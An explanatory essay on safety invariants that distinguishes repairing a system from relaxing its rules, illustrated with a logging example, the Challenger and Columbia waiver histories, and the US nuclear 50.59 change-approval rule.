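# Who may weaken a safety guarantee: relaxations, bugfixes and the approval each needs

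## What a safety invariant is, and how repairing one differs from relaxing it

A safety invariant is a property that a system must never violate. Railway signals must never send two trains onto the same stretch of track. A transfer between two bank accounts must never create money. A program that acts on a company's servers may have to log everything it does. Engineers write these properties down and check them with automated tests, inspections and monitors that run alongside the system. When a check fails, the organisation can make it pass by repairing the system so that it obeys the rule, or by relaxing the rule so that the system's behaviour no longer counts as a violation.

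Space agencies, nuclear regulators, software companies and AI developers all have to decide who may loosen a rule, and they disagree about how much approval that should take. Their disagreement is hard to follow without a precise account of how loosening a rule differs from repairing it, and computer science provides most of that account.

### Invariants and safety properties

Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) explains safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do. Lamport uses "invariant" to mean a formula that is true in all states of all possible executions. These include states that no test has visited and no user has yet encountered.

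The standard formal treatment comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property holds for a program if every execution the program can produce lies in that set. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and the bad thing has to be irremediable: once it has happened, nothing later can undo it. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

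σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any continuation. So a violation happens at an identifiable point, and a finite record is enough to prove it. Liveness properties behave the other way round. However long the good thing has failed to arrive, it might still come, and no finite record can show that the system has broken the rule.

Many safety rules concern a system's history rather than a single state, but Lamport points out that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. Hillel Wayne, in *safety and liveness*, gives the example "x never changes to a value it's been before", which becomes a condition one can check in each state if a new variable records the past values of x. Similarly, the rule that every action must be logged becomes an invariant if one variable holds the set of actions taken and another holds the set of actions with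 a log entry. The invariant is that, in every state, the first set is a subset of the second.

### Two ways to make a check pass

Let S be the set of behaviours the rule permits and I the set of behaviours the system can produce. The invariant holds when I ⊆ S, meaning the rule permits everything the system can do. A failed check has found at least one behaviour in I that is not in S.

A bugfix leaves S unchanged and removes the offending behaviour from I, which shrinks the part of I that lies outside S. I as a whole may not shrink, although bugfixes are usually described as shrinking it. For example, repairing a logger replaces a run with a missing entry by a run with the entry present, so I loses one member and may gain another. A relaxation enlarges S until it includes what the system already does. A revised rule that permits something the old one forbade is a relaxation with respect to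 that thing, even if it also forbids some new things.

Either change restores I ⊆ S, but both have drawbacks, even the bugfix. The newsletter Computer Things notes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A team could fix a faulty logger by making the system refuse to act whenever the log is unavailable. This is a true repair, but the system then stops working for users whenever the log does. Drawbacks like this are one reason teams ask for relaxations.

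### Three unlogged actions in ten thousand

Suppose a rule requires a system to log every action. A test runs the system through 10,000 actions and finds 3 with no log entry. The test fails because it allows no missing entries. The team considers four patches.

| Patch | What the team edits | Entries still missing per 10,000 actions | Next test result | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the logger | The code that writes entries | 0, if the repair is complete | Pass | Bugfix |
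| Exempt a class of actions | The scope of the rule | About 3 | Pass | Relaxation |
| Raise the tolerance to 5 in 10,000 | The pass mark | About 3 | Usually a pass | Relaxation |
| Record the gap as a known issue | The status of the finding | About 3 | Depends on the tool | Relaxation, if the record lets the system carry on |

The exemption covers more than the three missing entries. Suppose all three came from automatic retries, which make up 400 of the 10,000 actions. If the team exempts retries, the rule allows the system to leave out all 400 entries, and the test will still pass if a later code change stops the logging of retries altogether.

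Raising the tolerance can change what kind of property a rule is, as well as how strict it is. "At most 5 missing entries in any 10,000 consecutive actions" is still a safety property, because a sixth missing entry proves a violation. "A loss rate below 0.05% in the long run" is not a safety property, because no finite log can disprove it, yet people who agree to the first rule can easily end up defending the second. The 5-entry test also separates good systems from bad ones poorly. If entries go missing independently at a steady 3 per 10,000, the unrepaired system passes about 92% of the time, and a system that loses 8 per 10,000 passes about one time in five. Even under the old zero-tolerance test, the unrepaired system passes about 5% of the time by luck, so a rerun can turn a failure into a pass without any patch.

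Tolerating a small failure rate can be reasonable, but testing can't ensure that rate for most concurrent programs. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, says he would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the times he ran it, and that extensive testing can achieve this for many programs. But concurrent processes can interleave in an enormous number of ways, and a test examines a tiny fraction of them. A program that has run correctly for years can start to fail often after a small change to the hardware or the operating system. If the logger loses entries because two processes occasionally collide, a measured loss rate of 3 in 10,000 applies only to the test machine on the day of the test, and next month's rate could be higher.

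The fourth patch is harder to classify because it can take two forms, which may carry the same label in the issue tracker. If the team records the gap and the test keeps failing and blocking releases, S has not changed and the record is just a note of work to do. If the record makes the test skip this failure, or lets a release go out despite it, the team has allowed the system to break the rule.

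A passing result shows that the sampled behaviours were inside S as it was defined that day, but not whether I or S was changed to get them there. In this example, an easy remedy is to keep the old test and run it several times on the new system. A repaired logger passes, but the other three patches leave the system unchanged, so it still fails most of the time.

### The usual forms of relaxation

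Relaxations seldom arrive under that name. These are the common forms, in terms of the logging rule:

- A new exemption takes some class of actions, such as retries, out of the rule.
- A moved threshold leaves the rule's wording intact and changes how many failures the check will put up with.
- A removed test leaves the written rule exactly as strict as before, with nothing to enforce it. Teams often have a decent reason, for instance that the test was slow or failed at random.
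- A redefined term changes what the rule covers without touching the sentence that states it. If "action" comes to mean "action that alters stored data", every read drops out of the log.
- An expired waiver that stays in force is a relaxation that nobody makes on any particular day. The team had permission to skip logging until March, March passed, and the exemption is still in the code. There is no patch for a reviewer to look at.
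- Accept-as-is means keeping the defect and changing the documented requirement to match it.

The nuclear industry has formal language for the last of these. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation *§ 72.170 Nonconforming materials, parts, or components* lists acceptance and repair as separate outcomes for a part that does not meet its requirements, which may be "accepted, rejected, repaired, or reworked". However, in a chapter of its inspection manual that it has since replaced, the NRC (2015) classified a change to a plant's licensing basis "to Accept an As-Found Condition" as final corrective action. Each classification is reasonable on its own terms, because the change does remove the mismatch between the plant and its paperwork.

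### Change control, waivers and the records they leave

Change control is the procedure that classifies a proposed change, decides who must approve it and records why. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces a typical version from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. An organisation first determines which types of change need control. It then reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it with explicit attention to security and privacy, documents the decision, makes the change if approved and keeps the records. The first step is important because a change outside the controlled types does not go to a reviewer.

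A waiver is permission to operate a system that does not meet a stated requirement. In terms of the two sets, it enlarges S for one system, often for a limited time, and leaves the rule unchanged for all others. NASA's software handbook uses the word only for permission given after a requirement has come under configuration control, meaning that its text can change only through a formal procedure. Permission given earlier is a "deviation". A request under NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) must explain why compliance is impossible or undesirable, how the risk to the public, the workforce and the crew will change, whether and when the project will eventually comply, and how it will manage the risk in the meantime. If human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their official spokespersons, must formally agree to it. NASA's handbook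 also calls for stating the waiver's scope and duration, and for keeping the request and the decision in a managed repository so that later projects can learn from them.

Compensating measures are extra safeguards that a project uses in the meantime to make up for a reduced one. For the faulty logger, a nightly job might compare the log with the servers' records and fill in what is missing. This makes the gap less harmful, but the invariant is still broken, because for some hours each day there are actions without entries. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* describes technical specifications that, for some reactor components, set both how long a reactor may run with the part broken and which compensating measures its owner must take.

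An audit trail, following NIST's glossary, is a chronological record that lets someone reconstruct the events leading to an outcome. In the logging example, the system's log and the history of changes to the logging rule are both audit trails. Someone who finds a gap in the log will need the change history to learn whether the gap was a fault or was permitted.

A governance-level decision is a recorded decision by named people who have authority over the rule and who sit above or outside the team making the change. A team leader's sign-off on a colleague's patch is a review, not a governance-level decision, unless the leader has authority over the rule and is outside the team. NASA calls the person or body in this position the "Approving Authority" and defines it by responsibility for overseeing the requirement. *Waiver FAQs*, an older NASA guidance document, gives a practical reason for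 telling the next level up about a change or waiver: people there may be relying on the requirement, for example in the risk analysis of a larger system, and those who waive it may not know this. Similarly, the team that owns the logger may not know that the security department relies on a complete log to investigate break-ins.

### Hard cases

Sometimes the rule was wrong from the start. Read literally, "log every action" covers the act of writing a log entry, which then needs its own entry, and so on without end, so no system that does anything can comply. The sensible repair is to change the rule. By the definition used here, that change is a relaxation, because it permits unlogged writes that the old text forbade. Some engineers would prefer to call it a bugfix to the specification. But that name depends on what the rule was intended to cover, which may not be written down anywhere, and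 anyone who finds a rule inconvenient can claim it was never meant to apply. Calling the change a relaxation does not mean it is wrong. NASA describes requests for relief as "an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements".

Ambiguous rules are harder because there are two candidates for S and nobody has chosen between them. The logging rule could mean that the entry must exist before the action takes place, or only that it must exist at some point afterwards. On the first reading, the three missing entries are violations. On the second, the rule is a liveness property, and the entries might still appear. A team that settles on the second reading after the test has failed can honestly say that it has clarified the rule, but anyone who relied on the first reading has lost the assurance that every action is logged before it happens.

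Rust programmers debated a similar case in the forum thread *Language vision regarding safety guarantees*. Mio, an input/output library, promises in its documentation that once a program has deregistered an event source, later polls will not return that source's token. A bug on Windows broke this promise, and Tokio, a larger library maintained by the same team, had relied on it for memory safety. According to one participant, no one doubted that mio had a bug. The question was whether the bug was a security vulnerability in mio or whether the fault lay with the code that relied on the promise for memory safety. Mio's maintainers accepted the bug as theirs. Another participant noted that if they had said they never meant to guarantee that property to clients, the security advisory would have gone to the clients instead. The program would have behaved the same either way. Participants discussed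 having authors mark in advance which promises others may rely on for safety, though some doubted that anyone can separate those promises cleanly from the rest.

In an emergency, there may be no time to find the person who could approve a relaxation. Suppose the logging service fails while operators are using the system to stop an intrusion. They can halt the system and keep the invariant, or act without a log, which is a relaxation however good the reason. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, a campus computing rule built on the NIST control, says that the change-control process should address emergency changes and the authorising of exceptions. NASA's procedure for relief has no separate track for urgent requests, and relief takes effect only once the request has approval and the appropriate authorities have accepted any added risk. An organisation can also plan for emergencies in the rule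 itself, for example by allowing unlogged actions during a declared outage on condition that someone reconstructs the entries within a day. Operators who then act during an outage are inside S, because whoever wrote the clause decided before the emergency to allow it.

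## The case for independent approval of every relaxation

Under the strictest policy, a team may never loosen a safety rule that its own system broke. The team can make bugfixes under ordinary review, but every relaxation, however small or sensible, needs a governance-level decision. The arguments for this policy concern motive, knowledge, precedent and accountability, and the best-documented evidence comes from NASA's loss of two Space Shuttles.

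A team facing a failed check suffers from delay immediately, through missed dates and overtime. If it relaxes the rule instead, the harm usually comes later and falls on someone else. In the logging example, the team ships on time and the security department discovers a year later that it can't reconstruct a break-in. This can skew the judgement of even an honest team, which will know many reasons why the three missing entries are harmless because it went looking for them. An outside approver is biased too, and will probably refuse too often, because they get the blame for an accident and little credit for a punctual release. Defenders of independent approval accept this because a team can recover from a late release but can't undo a safety violation.

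The team may also not know who else relies on the rule. Someone who sees the whole system is more likely to notice that another safeguard depends on it.

People judge each exception against the last one, so a team that has exempted retries will find it easier to exempt health checks, and then cached reads. Each step looks small, but the steps add up, and nobody inside the team has the job of comparing the current rule with the original.

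Finally, when someone relaxes a guarantee by editing a number in a test file, nobody is accountable for the decision. After an accident, investigators can find the number, but nobody will defend it. Requiring a named person to sign for the change gives that person a reason to ask questions first.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced how NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept a joint that did not work as designed.

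Each booster came in segments that workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these "field joints", the second as a backup to the first, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the metal parts of the joint bent apart, although the designers had predicted they would close. This could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, asked for a redesign, and by January 1979 they were calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disputed the measurements, and the joint kept its basic design.

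A programme rule required nearly all flight subsystems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the Shuttle could still end the mission safely after a failure. In 1980 NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, its label for parts whose complete failure could kill the crew but which have a backup. NASA also noted in the entry that nobody knew whether the backup would seal once pressure in the motor had passed about 40% of its expected maximum. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall removed the R, so the joint no longer counted as having a backup, and listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew. This was an honest correction, but it put on record that the joint broke the fail-safe rule.

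NASA could have redesigned the joint, but it granted a waiver permitting the violation. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials indicated in interviews that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied. He told the Commission that people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had. Glynn Lunney, who managed the programme from Johnson Space Center, said he had assumed that the backup would work except when the parts happened to fit together badly, a qualification the waiver did not contain.

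The designers had expected no erosion of the rings at all, but the second Shuttle flight came back with a groove 0.053 inches deep in one of them. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. Managers accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying. A year later, the coldest launch so far let hot gas past the first ring in two field joints. An 18-page analysis for the next flight shrank to a single chart by the time it reached headquarters. The chart listed the erosion as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the previous year's review, so one exception was used to justify the next. NASA had struck that redundancy from its own list more than two years before.

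In June 1985 inspectors opened a different joint, the one between the nozzle and the motor, on a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070, and the second ring had eroded too. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, and a Marshall committee placed a "launch constraint" on all later flights. Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stood until someone had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight.

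Mulloy then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting data at the pre-flight review to show that the latest damage was within NASA's experience and that the earlier analysis still held. This test is much easier than the written one, because a team can pass it while expecting the problem to recur, as long as it is no worse than before. It is also a relaxation by redefinition, since the word "constraint" stayed in the records while the condition for lifting one changed.

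The constraint did not cover the field joint, whose failure later killed the crew. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not placed a constraint on that joint too, since the nozzle result had discredited the kind of analysis used for both. He answered that damage to a second ring had been new, whereas the field joint's first ring had always sealed despite some erosion. NASA's rules required project offices to report constraints to the programme office in Houston, but Marshall did not do so. The Commission found that neither the programme manager nor the head of spaceflight at headquarters knew of the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

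In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, said Marshall had wanted old items off the list. When the Commission's chairman asked why he would close an unsolved problem, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake. But because of the entry, the quality staff who checked for open problems at readiness reviews had nothing to raise. Both men also said that the launch constraint had still been in force and that they had waived it for Challenger, but the Commission found no record of that waiver.

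### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal. At NASA this happened in cycles. Engineers saw an unexpected signal, formally recognised it as a risk, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and NASA launched. The Shuttle's safe return then became part of the evidence in the next cycle.

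The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, and arithmetic supports the comparison. Challenger's last launch was the 25th Shuttle flight. If the joint had had a 1-in-25 chance of causing a disaster on each launch, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been more than one in three.

More surprisingly, Vaughan argues that the people involved mostly followed the rules. NASA had a procedure for waiving requirements and lifting constraints, and managers used it. She rejects the popular story that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. The Commission's evidence supports her about the waivers but less well about the reporting, because Marshall broke the rule about telling Houston. However, the Commission also found that NASA had scattered its reporting requirements over many documents, with little agreement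 about which applied. In March 1983, the same month as the waiver, the programme office had also stopped requiring Marshall to report most flight-safety problems to it. The director of safety at Johnson had proposed that change and later described it as streamlining.

If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would have achieved little, because the engineers and managers had all learned what was normal from the same series of flights. Advocates of independent approval conclude that the decision should involve someone who did not share that experience, or at least someone whose job is to compare current practice with the original requirement.

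### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost Columbia in a similar way. A piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank during launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing, and the Shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts that the original specification prohibited the tank from shedding debris from its critical zone, except for what normal heating wore away, and that designers built the Shuttle's heat shield to withstand only very light impacts.

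The first Shuttle flight, by Columbia in 1981, did not meet this requirement, and workers replaced more than 300 tiles afterward. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. On about one in ten of the flights with good enough pictures to tell, large pieces came off the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank attached to the Shuttle.

NASA changed how it classified violations of the specification without ever rewriting the specification itself. When the bipod ramp first lost foam, in 1983, the programme recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that NASA had to fix the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after workers repaired the damaged tiles, and the closing documents did not mention correcting the cause of the foam loss. In 1992 another large piece of foam tore the biggest hole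 in the Shuttle's tiles up to that time. One office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another closed a separate anomaly by saying the foam was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Accepting a risk implies that one exists, so the two offices disagreed about whether there was a danger, and the Shuttle flew anyway.

By 2002 many people at NASA saw foam loss as a maintenance problem. That October, foam from the external tank's bipod ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. The group that studied launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. The programme's control board declined and asked the tank project to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, after the next scheduled launch. It then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return. CBS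 News' *Shuttle Foam Had History Of Problems* describes documents in which NASA judged the tank "safe to fly with no new concerns and no added risk" for the next flight, by Endeavour. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board ranked the decision to accept that reasoning among those most directly linked to the accident.

Ride, who also served on this investigation, asked a NASA manager named Halsell whether the other label would have changed anything. According to Fox News' *NASA foam that fell from earlier shuttle not a hazard*, he told her it "would have made no difference", because managers had already ordered a study. He was formally wrong, since an anomaly would have required an answer before the next launch and the study did not. But he may have been right in practice, because managers had closed the earlier anomalies without stopping the foam, and the people who closed them worked for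 the programme that wanted to fly.

### An authority outside the programme

The Board recommended taking the decision away from those people and giving it to an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would be responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. Graham Warwick reported Board member Stephen Turcotte's reason, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." Only the authority could grant a waiver. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so the programme would not have made the October 2002 decision. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

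NASA first placed the authority in the office of its Chief Engineer. The Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel that assessed NASA's response, concluded in a report carried by SpaceRef that this took technical requirements out of the Shuttle managers' direct control and provided a check on waiver requests. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center for independent tests and analysis. Approvers need this kind of help because they will usually agree with the applicant if they have only the applicant's data.

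The spaceflight programme rules that NASA issued in 2021 apply the same principle across the agency. A programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and results. Separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health get their powers through a different chain that also ends at the NASA Administrator, and NASA funds them from outside the programme's budget. A manager who wants relief from a technical requirement must justify it to the authority responsible for that requirement. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can take a formal dissent to higher levels of management. The separation is less complete than the one the Board proposed, because the engineering chain runs through the directors of NASA's field centres, which depend on programmes for much of their work.

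It is hard to say how much safer this made the Shuttle. Some members of the Task Group wrote that NASA had concentrated on the Board's listed recommendations and missed chances to deal with deeper habits, so that "many fundamental concerns persist". NASA flew 22 more Shuttle missions and lost none. But it had lost two of the first 113, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three even without any improvement.

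### Why approval was not enough

Critics of the strict position can point out that people above the team knew a good deal about the problem with Challenger's joint and still approved the flights. Officials in Houston and at headquarters signed the 1983 waiver. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and recommended continuing to fly, and another Shuttle took off eight days later. The Commission thought that this briefing alone should have led to corrective action before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later criticised Columbia's managers for deferring to cumbersome regulations when they should have attended to the fundamentals of safety. On this evidence, requiring one more approval might only have added a formality.

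I think the critics are right about signatures.

 The reply from the strict side is that an approval protects people only under certain conditions, and that these approvals lacked them.

One condition is that the approver be independent. The headquarters official who signed the waiver worked in the office responsible for flying the Shuttle. At Marshall, the Commission noted, the director of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. NASA's Chief Engineer, Milton Silveira, was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his 20 staff worked on Shuttle reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. Silveira said that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no dependable backup, he would have insisted on a design change. This is weak evidence, because such things are easier to say after an accident,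 but he had no launch date to meet. Independence doesn't guarantee strictness, though, since a safety director proposed cutting the reports to Houston.

Expiry dates are meant to stop a temporary permission from becoming permanent. Shuttles flew under the 1983 waiver for almost three years. The 1985 waivers each covered one flight, but Mulloy renewed them every time. An expiry date therefore does little if the same person can renew the permission on the same argument. Someone independent has to review the permission when it expires, using new evidence. Flights also have to stop if the decision is late; the foam study had a deadline, but no launch depended on meeting it.

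The burden of proof probably mattered most in the decision to launch Challenger. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and one of them told the vice president for engineering to put on his "management hat". According to the Commission's chronology, they returned and said that temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. If those who wanted to launch had been required to show that it was safe, inconclusive data would not have been enough to proceed.

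The data also contained stronger evidence than anyone in the discussion realised. Managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. People who have to prove that a launch is safe have a reason to look at the undamaged flights too.

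Taken literally, this burden would have grounded the Shuttle permanently, because every part that failed the fail-safe requirement needed a waiver and nobody could prove that a rocket was safe. In a workable version, the applicant must state how much risk the relaxation adds and support the figure with evidence other than the survival of earlier flights. Thiokol's 0.090-inch limit was an attempt at this. When a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, it showed that the model behind the limit could fail. Under a real burden of proof, permission to fly with either joint would have lapsed that day until someone had a better model.

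## The case for letting operators approve small changes against written criteria

Someone has to spend time judging whether a change has been proved safe. Staff at a nuclear power station constantly swap valves for newer models, reroute cables, reword procedures and recalculate what would happen in an accident. If a regulator had to approve all of this, its reviewers would spend most of their time on valves and cables. The few dangerous proposals would wait in the same queue, as would proposals that make the plant safer. Reviewers with too much to read also tend to sign whatever arrives, and empty signatures like these failed to protect the Shuttle.

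Under the graded view, an operator may approve a small change itself if the change meets criteria the regulator has published in advance. Larger changes still need outside approval. The operator must write down why a change meets the criteria, and inspectors can read the reasons later. US nuclear regulation has worked this way since 1962, under a rule the industry calls "50.59" after its place in title 10 of the federal regulations. Because the operator has an interest in finding that its own changes qualify, the arrangement depends on good criteria and careful checking.

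### How a change moves through 50.59

An operator must give the NRC a safety analysis report before it can run a reactor. The report describes the plant and its procedures and includes calculations of how the plant would withstand a list of accidents. The operator then keeps the report up to date. The rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers changes to anything the updated report describes.

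The operator first works out whether 50.59 applies. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of its inspection manual, explains that security plans, emergency facilities, quality assurance and maintenance have their own change rules. If the change would alter a technical specification, an operating limit written into the licence, the operator can skip the 50.59 analysis but must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment.

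The next step is screening, the first test of whether a change needs full review. An engineer asks whether the change could harm a function that the report describes, the way operators control that function, or the calculations that show it will work. Any harm counts at this stage, however small, so a change with one good effect and one small bad effect still goes forward to evaluation. An equivalent replacement part usually does not. Searching the report for the part's name is not enough, because the report may never mention a pump's bearings but does describe what the pump must do, and new bearings could affect that.

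In the evaluation, the operator asks whether the change would do any of eight things:

1. make an accident that the report already analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment that matters to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. raise the radiation dose from an analysed accident more than minimally;
4. raise the dose from an equipment malfunction more than minimally;
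5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding or the containment building;
8. depart from the methods of calculation behind the safety analysis.

If the answer to any criterion is yes, the operator needs an amendment before going ahead. Good effects can't cancel bad ones, so an operator can't justify a less reliable pump by pointing out that the same project makes pipe breaks rarer. It also can't use a conservative change to hide another change, since it must evaluate each one separately unless they depend on each other to work.

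The eighth criterion deals with relaxing the check itself. A new computer model may predict a lower dose for the same plant, and the difference looks like spare margin for physical changes. So the rule lets an operator alter part of a method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and lets it switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the purpose. NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), an earlier guide for inspectors, explains that a revised method is conservative if it puts the prediction closer to the limit, because the operator then has less room for later changes.

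If all eight answers are no, the operator can make the change but must keep a written evaluation giving its reasons. The evaluation may be short for a minor change, but another qualified person must be able to follow the reasoning without asking whoever wrote it, and the NRC does not accept a checklist. Operators keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months they send the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation.

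That report leaves out changes that stopped at screening. The operator should keep a record of those under its quality programme, and inspectors can ask to see it, but the operator doesn't send it to the NRC. If an engineer wrongly decides that a change has no bad effects, an inspector will discover the mistake only by choosing that record to review.

For changes that do need an amendment, operators persuaded the NRC to allow some work before it makes a decision. They pointed out that large modifications can take months or years to install. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the present rule, the NRC accepted that an operator may install equipment at its own risk, provided that the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. This saves time, but a reviewer may have to refuse a system that is already installed.

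### From "may be increased" to "more than a minimal increase"

Until 1999 the test was much stricter on paper. An operator needed NRC approval if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", with no allowance for small increases. Almost any physical change to a reactor might slightly increase one of these, so an operator who read the rule literally would have sought approval for a great many changes.

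Many operators did not read the rule literally. In 1989 the industry issued its own guidance, NSAC-125, and many companies based their procedures on it. In a paper to the commissioners, NRC (1997), the agency's staff found the industry's process generally sound but could not endorse it, partly because it treated increases in probability or consequences differently from the rule. The staff attributed the everyday difficulties to unclear wording that regulators and operators interpreted differently. In March 1998 the commissioners told the staff to rewrite the rule so that operators could make changes without approval if these caused only minimal increases in probability or consequences. A later staff paper, NRC (1999), records that "minimal" was to mean more than negligible.

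Practice no longer matched the text of the NRC's rule, so the agency changed the text, which to some extent resembles accepting a defective part as is. However, the NRC made the change openly, publishing a proposal and allowing 60 days for comment. Sixty organisations and individuals replied, including 35 utilities with power reactors and 6 private individuals, so the public record came mostly from companies that would gain from the change.

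The NRC also had a technical reason. A very small increase in accident probability or dose could not have changed its original decisions to license these plants, because those decisions rested on coarse information. The NRC had sorted accidents into rough groups, such as those likely to happen once in the life of the plant and those unlikely to happen at all. It had usually assumed that equipment would fail, without estimating how often, and had set dose limits cautiously. This reasoning is persuasive for any one change, but less so for a long series of them.

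The 1999 rule dropped the phrase "unreviewed safety question", the official name for a change that needed approval. The agency thought the name confused whether a change is safe with whether the operator may decide that alone. A safe change can still need approval, because the evaluation is meant to find changes that might undermine the reasons for granting the licence.

### How small steps add up

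The rule does not define "minimal". The working definition comes from *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations*, known as NEI 96-07, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote and the NRC endorsed in 2000 after commenting on drafts. For radiation doses it gives a numerical test. If D is the calculated dose from an accident now, L is the legal limit and G is the figure that the NRC's own reviewers use as a guideline for that accident, the operator may accept a new dose D′ without approval when

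D′ ≤ D + 0.1 × (L − D) and D′ ≤ G.

The operator may approve a change that raises the dose by up to a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the limit, as long as the new dose stays within the guideline. In one of the NRC's worked examples, workers damage nuclear fuel while moving it, and someone at the edge of the site receives a thyroid dose of 50 rem. The limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75. A tenth of the gap is 25 rem, so the operator may approve a change that raises the dose to 70 rem.

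Suppose the operator now makes ten changes, each as large as the test permits. Only the last column below applies the guideline. The column based on the original gap shows what would happen if the permitted step never shrank, which is not the NRC's test.

| Changes made | A tenth of the original gap each time (rem) | A tenth of the remaining gap each time (rem) | The actual test, with the guideline of 75 (rem) |
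|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 97.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 175 | 152.4 | 75 |
| 10 | 300 | 212.8 | 75 |

Each step takes a share of the remaining margin, so the dose can never reach 300 rem this way. But without the guideline, ten steps would still use up 65% of the original margin. The guideline is the main limit in this example, since the first full step already reaches it.

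The limit on each increase does not by itself stop an operator from splitting a large increase into parts. In another of the NRC's examples, the dose rises from 25 to 65 rem. The new dose is below the guideline, but the change needs approval because the 40 rem increase exceeds the permitted 27.5. Two unrelated changes of 20 rem each would both pass and reach the same 65 rem. Operators must evaluate interdependent changes together, so they cannot split one project to avoid approval, but this requirement does not apply to separate projects.

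The NRC also allows a small, fixed increase. It regards differences of about 0.1 rem as within the uncertainty of the calculation, so they need no approval even when the main test fails. If a plant's calculated dose is 77 rem, already above the guideline, the operator may go to 77.1 but not to 77.2. It is less clear from the example whether the operator may then treat 77.1 as the new starting point and add another 0.1. This could matter in the control room, where the limit is only 5 rem. If repeated increases are allowed, a plant that starts at 4 rem could reach the limit by adding 0.1 rem ten times, with only the limit itself to prevent further increases.

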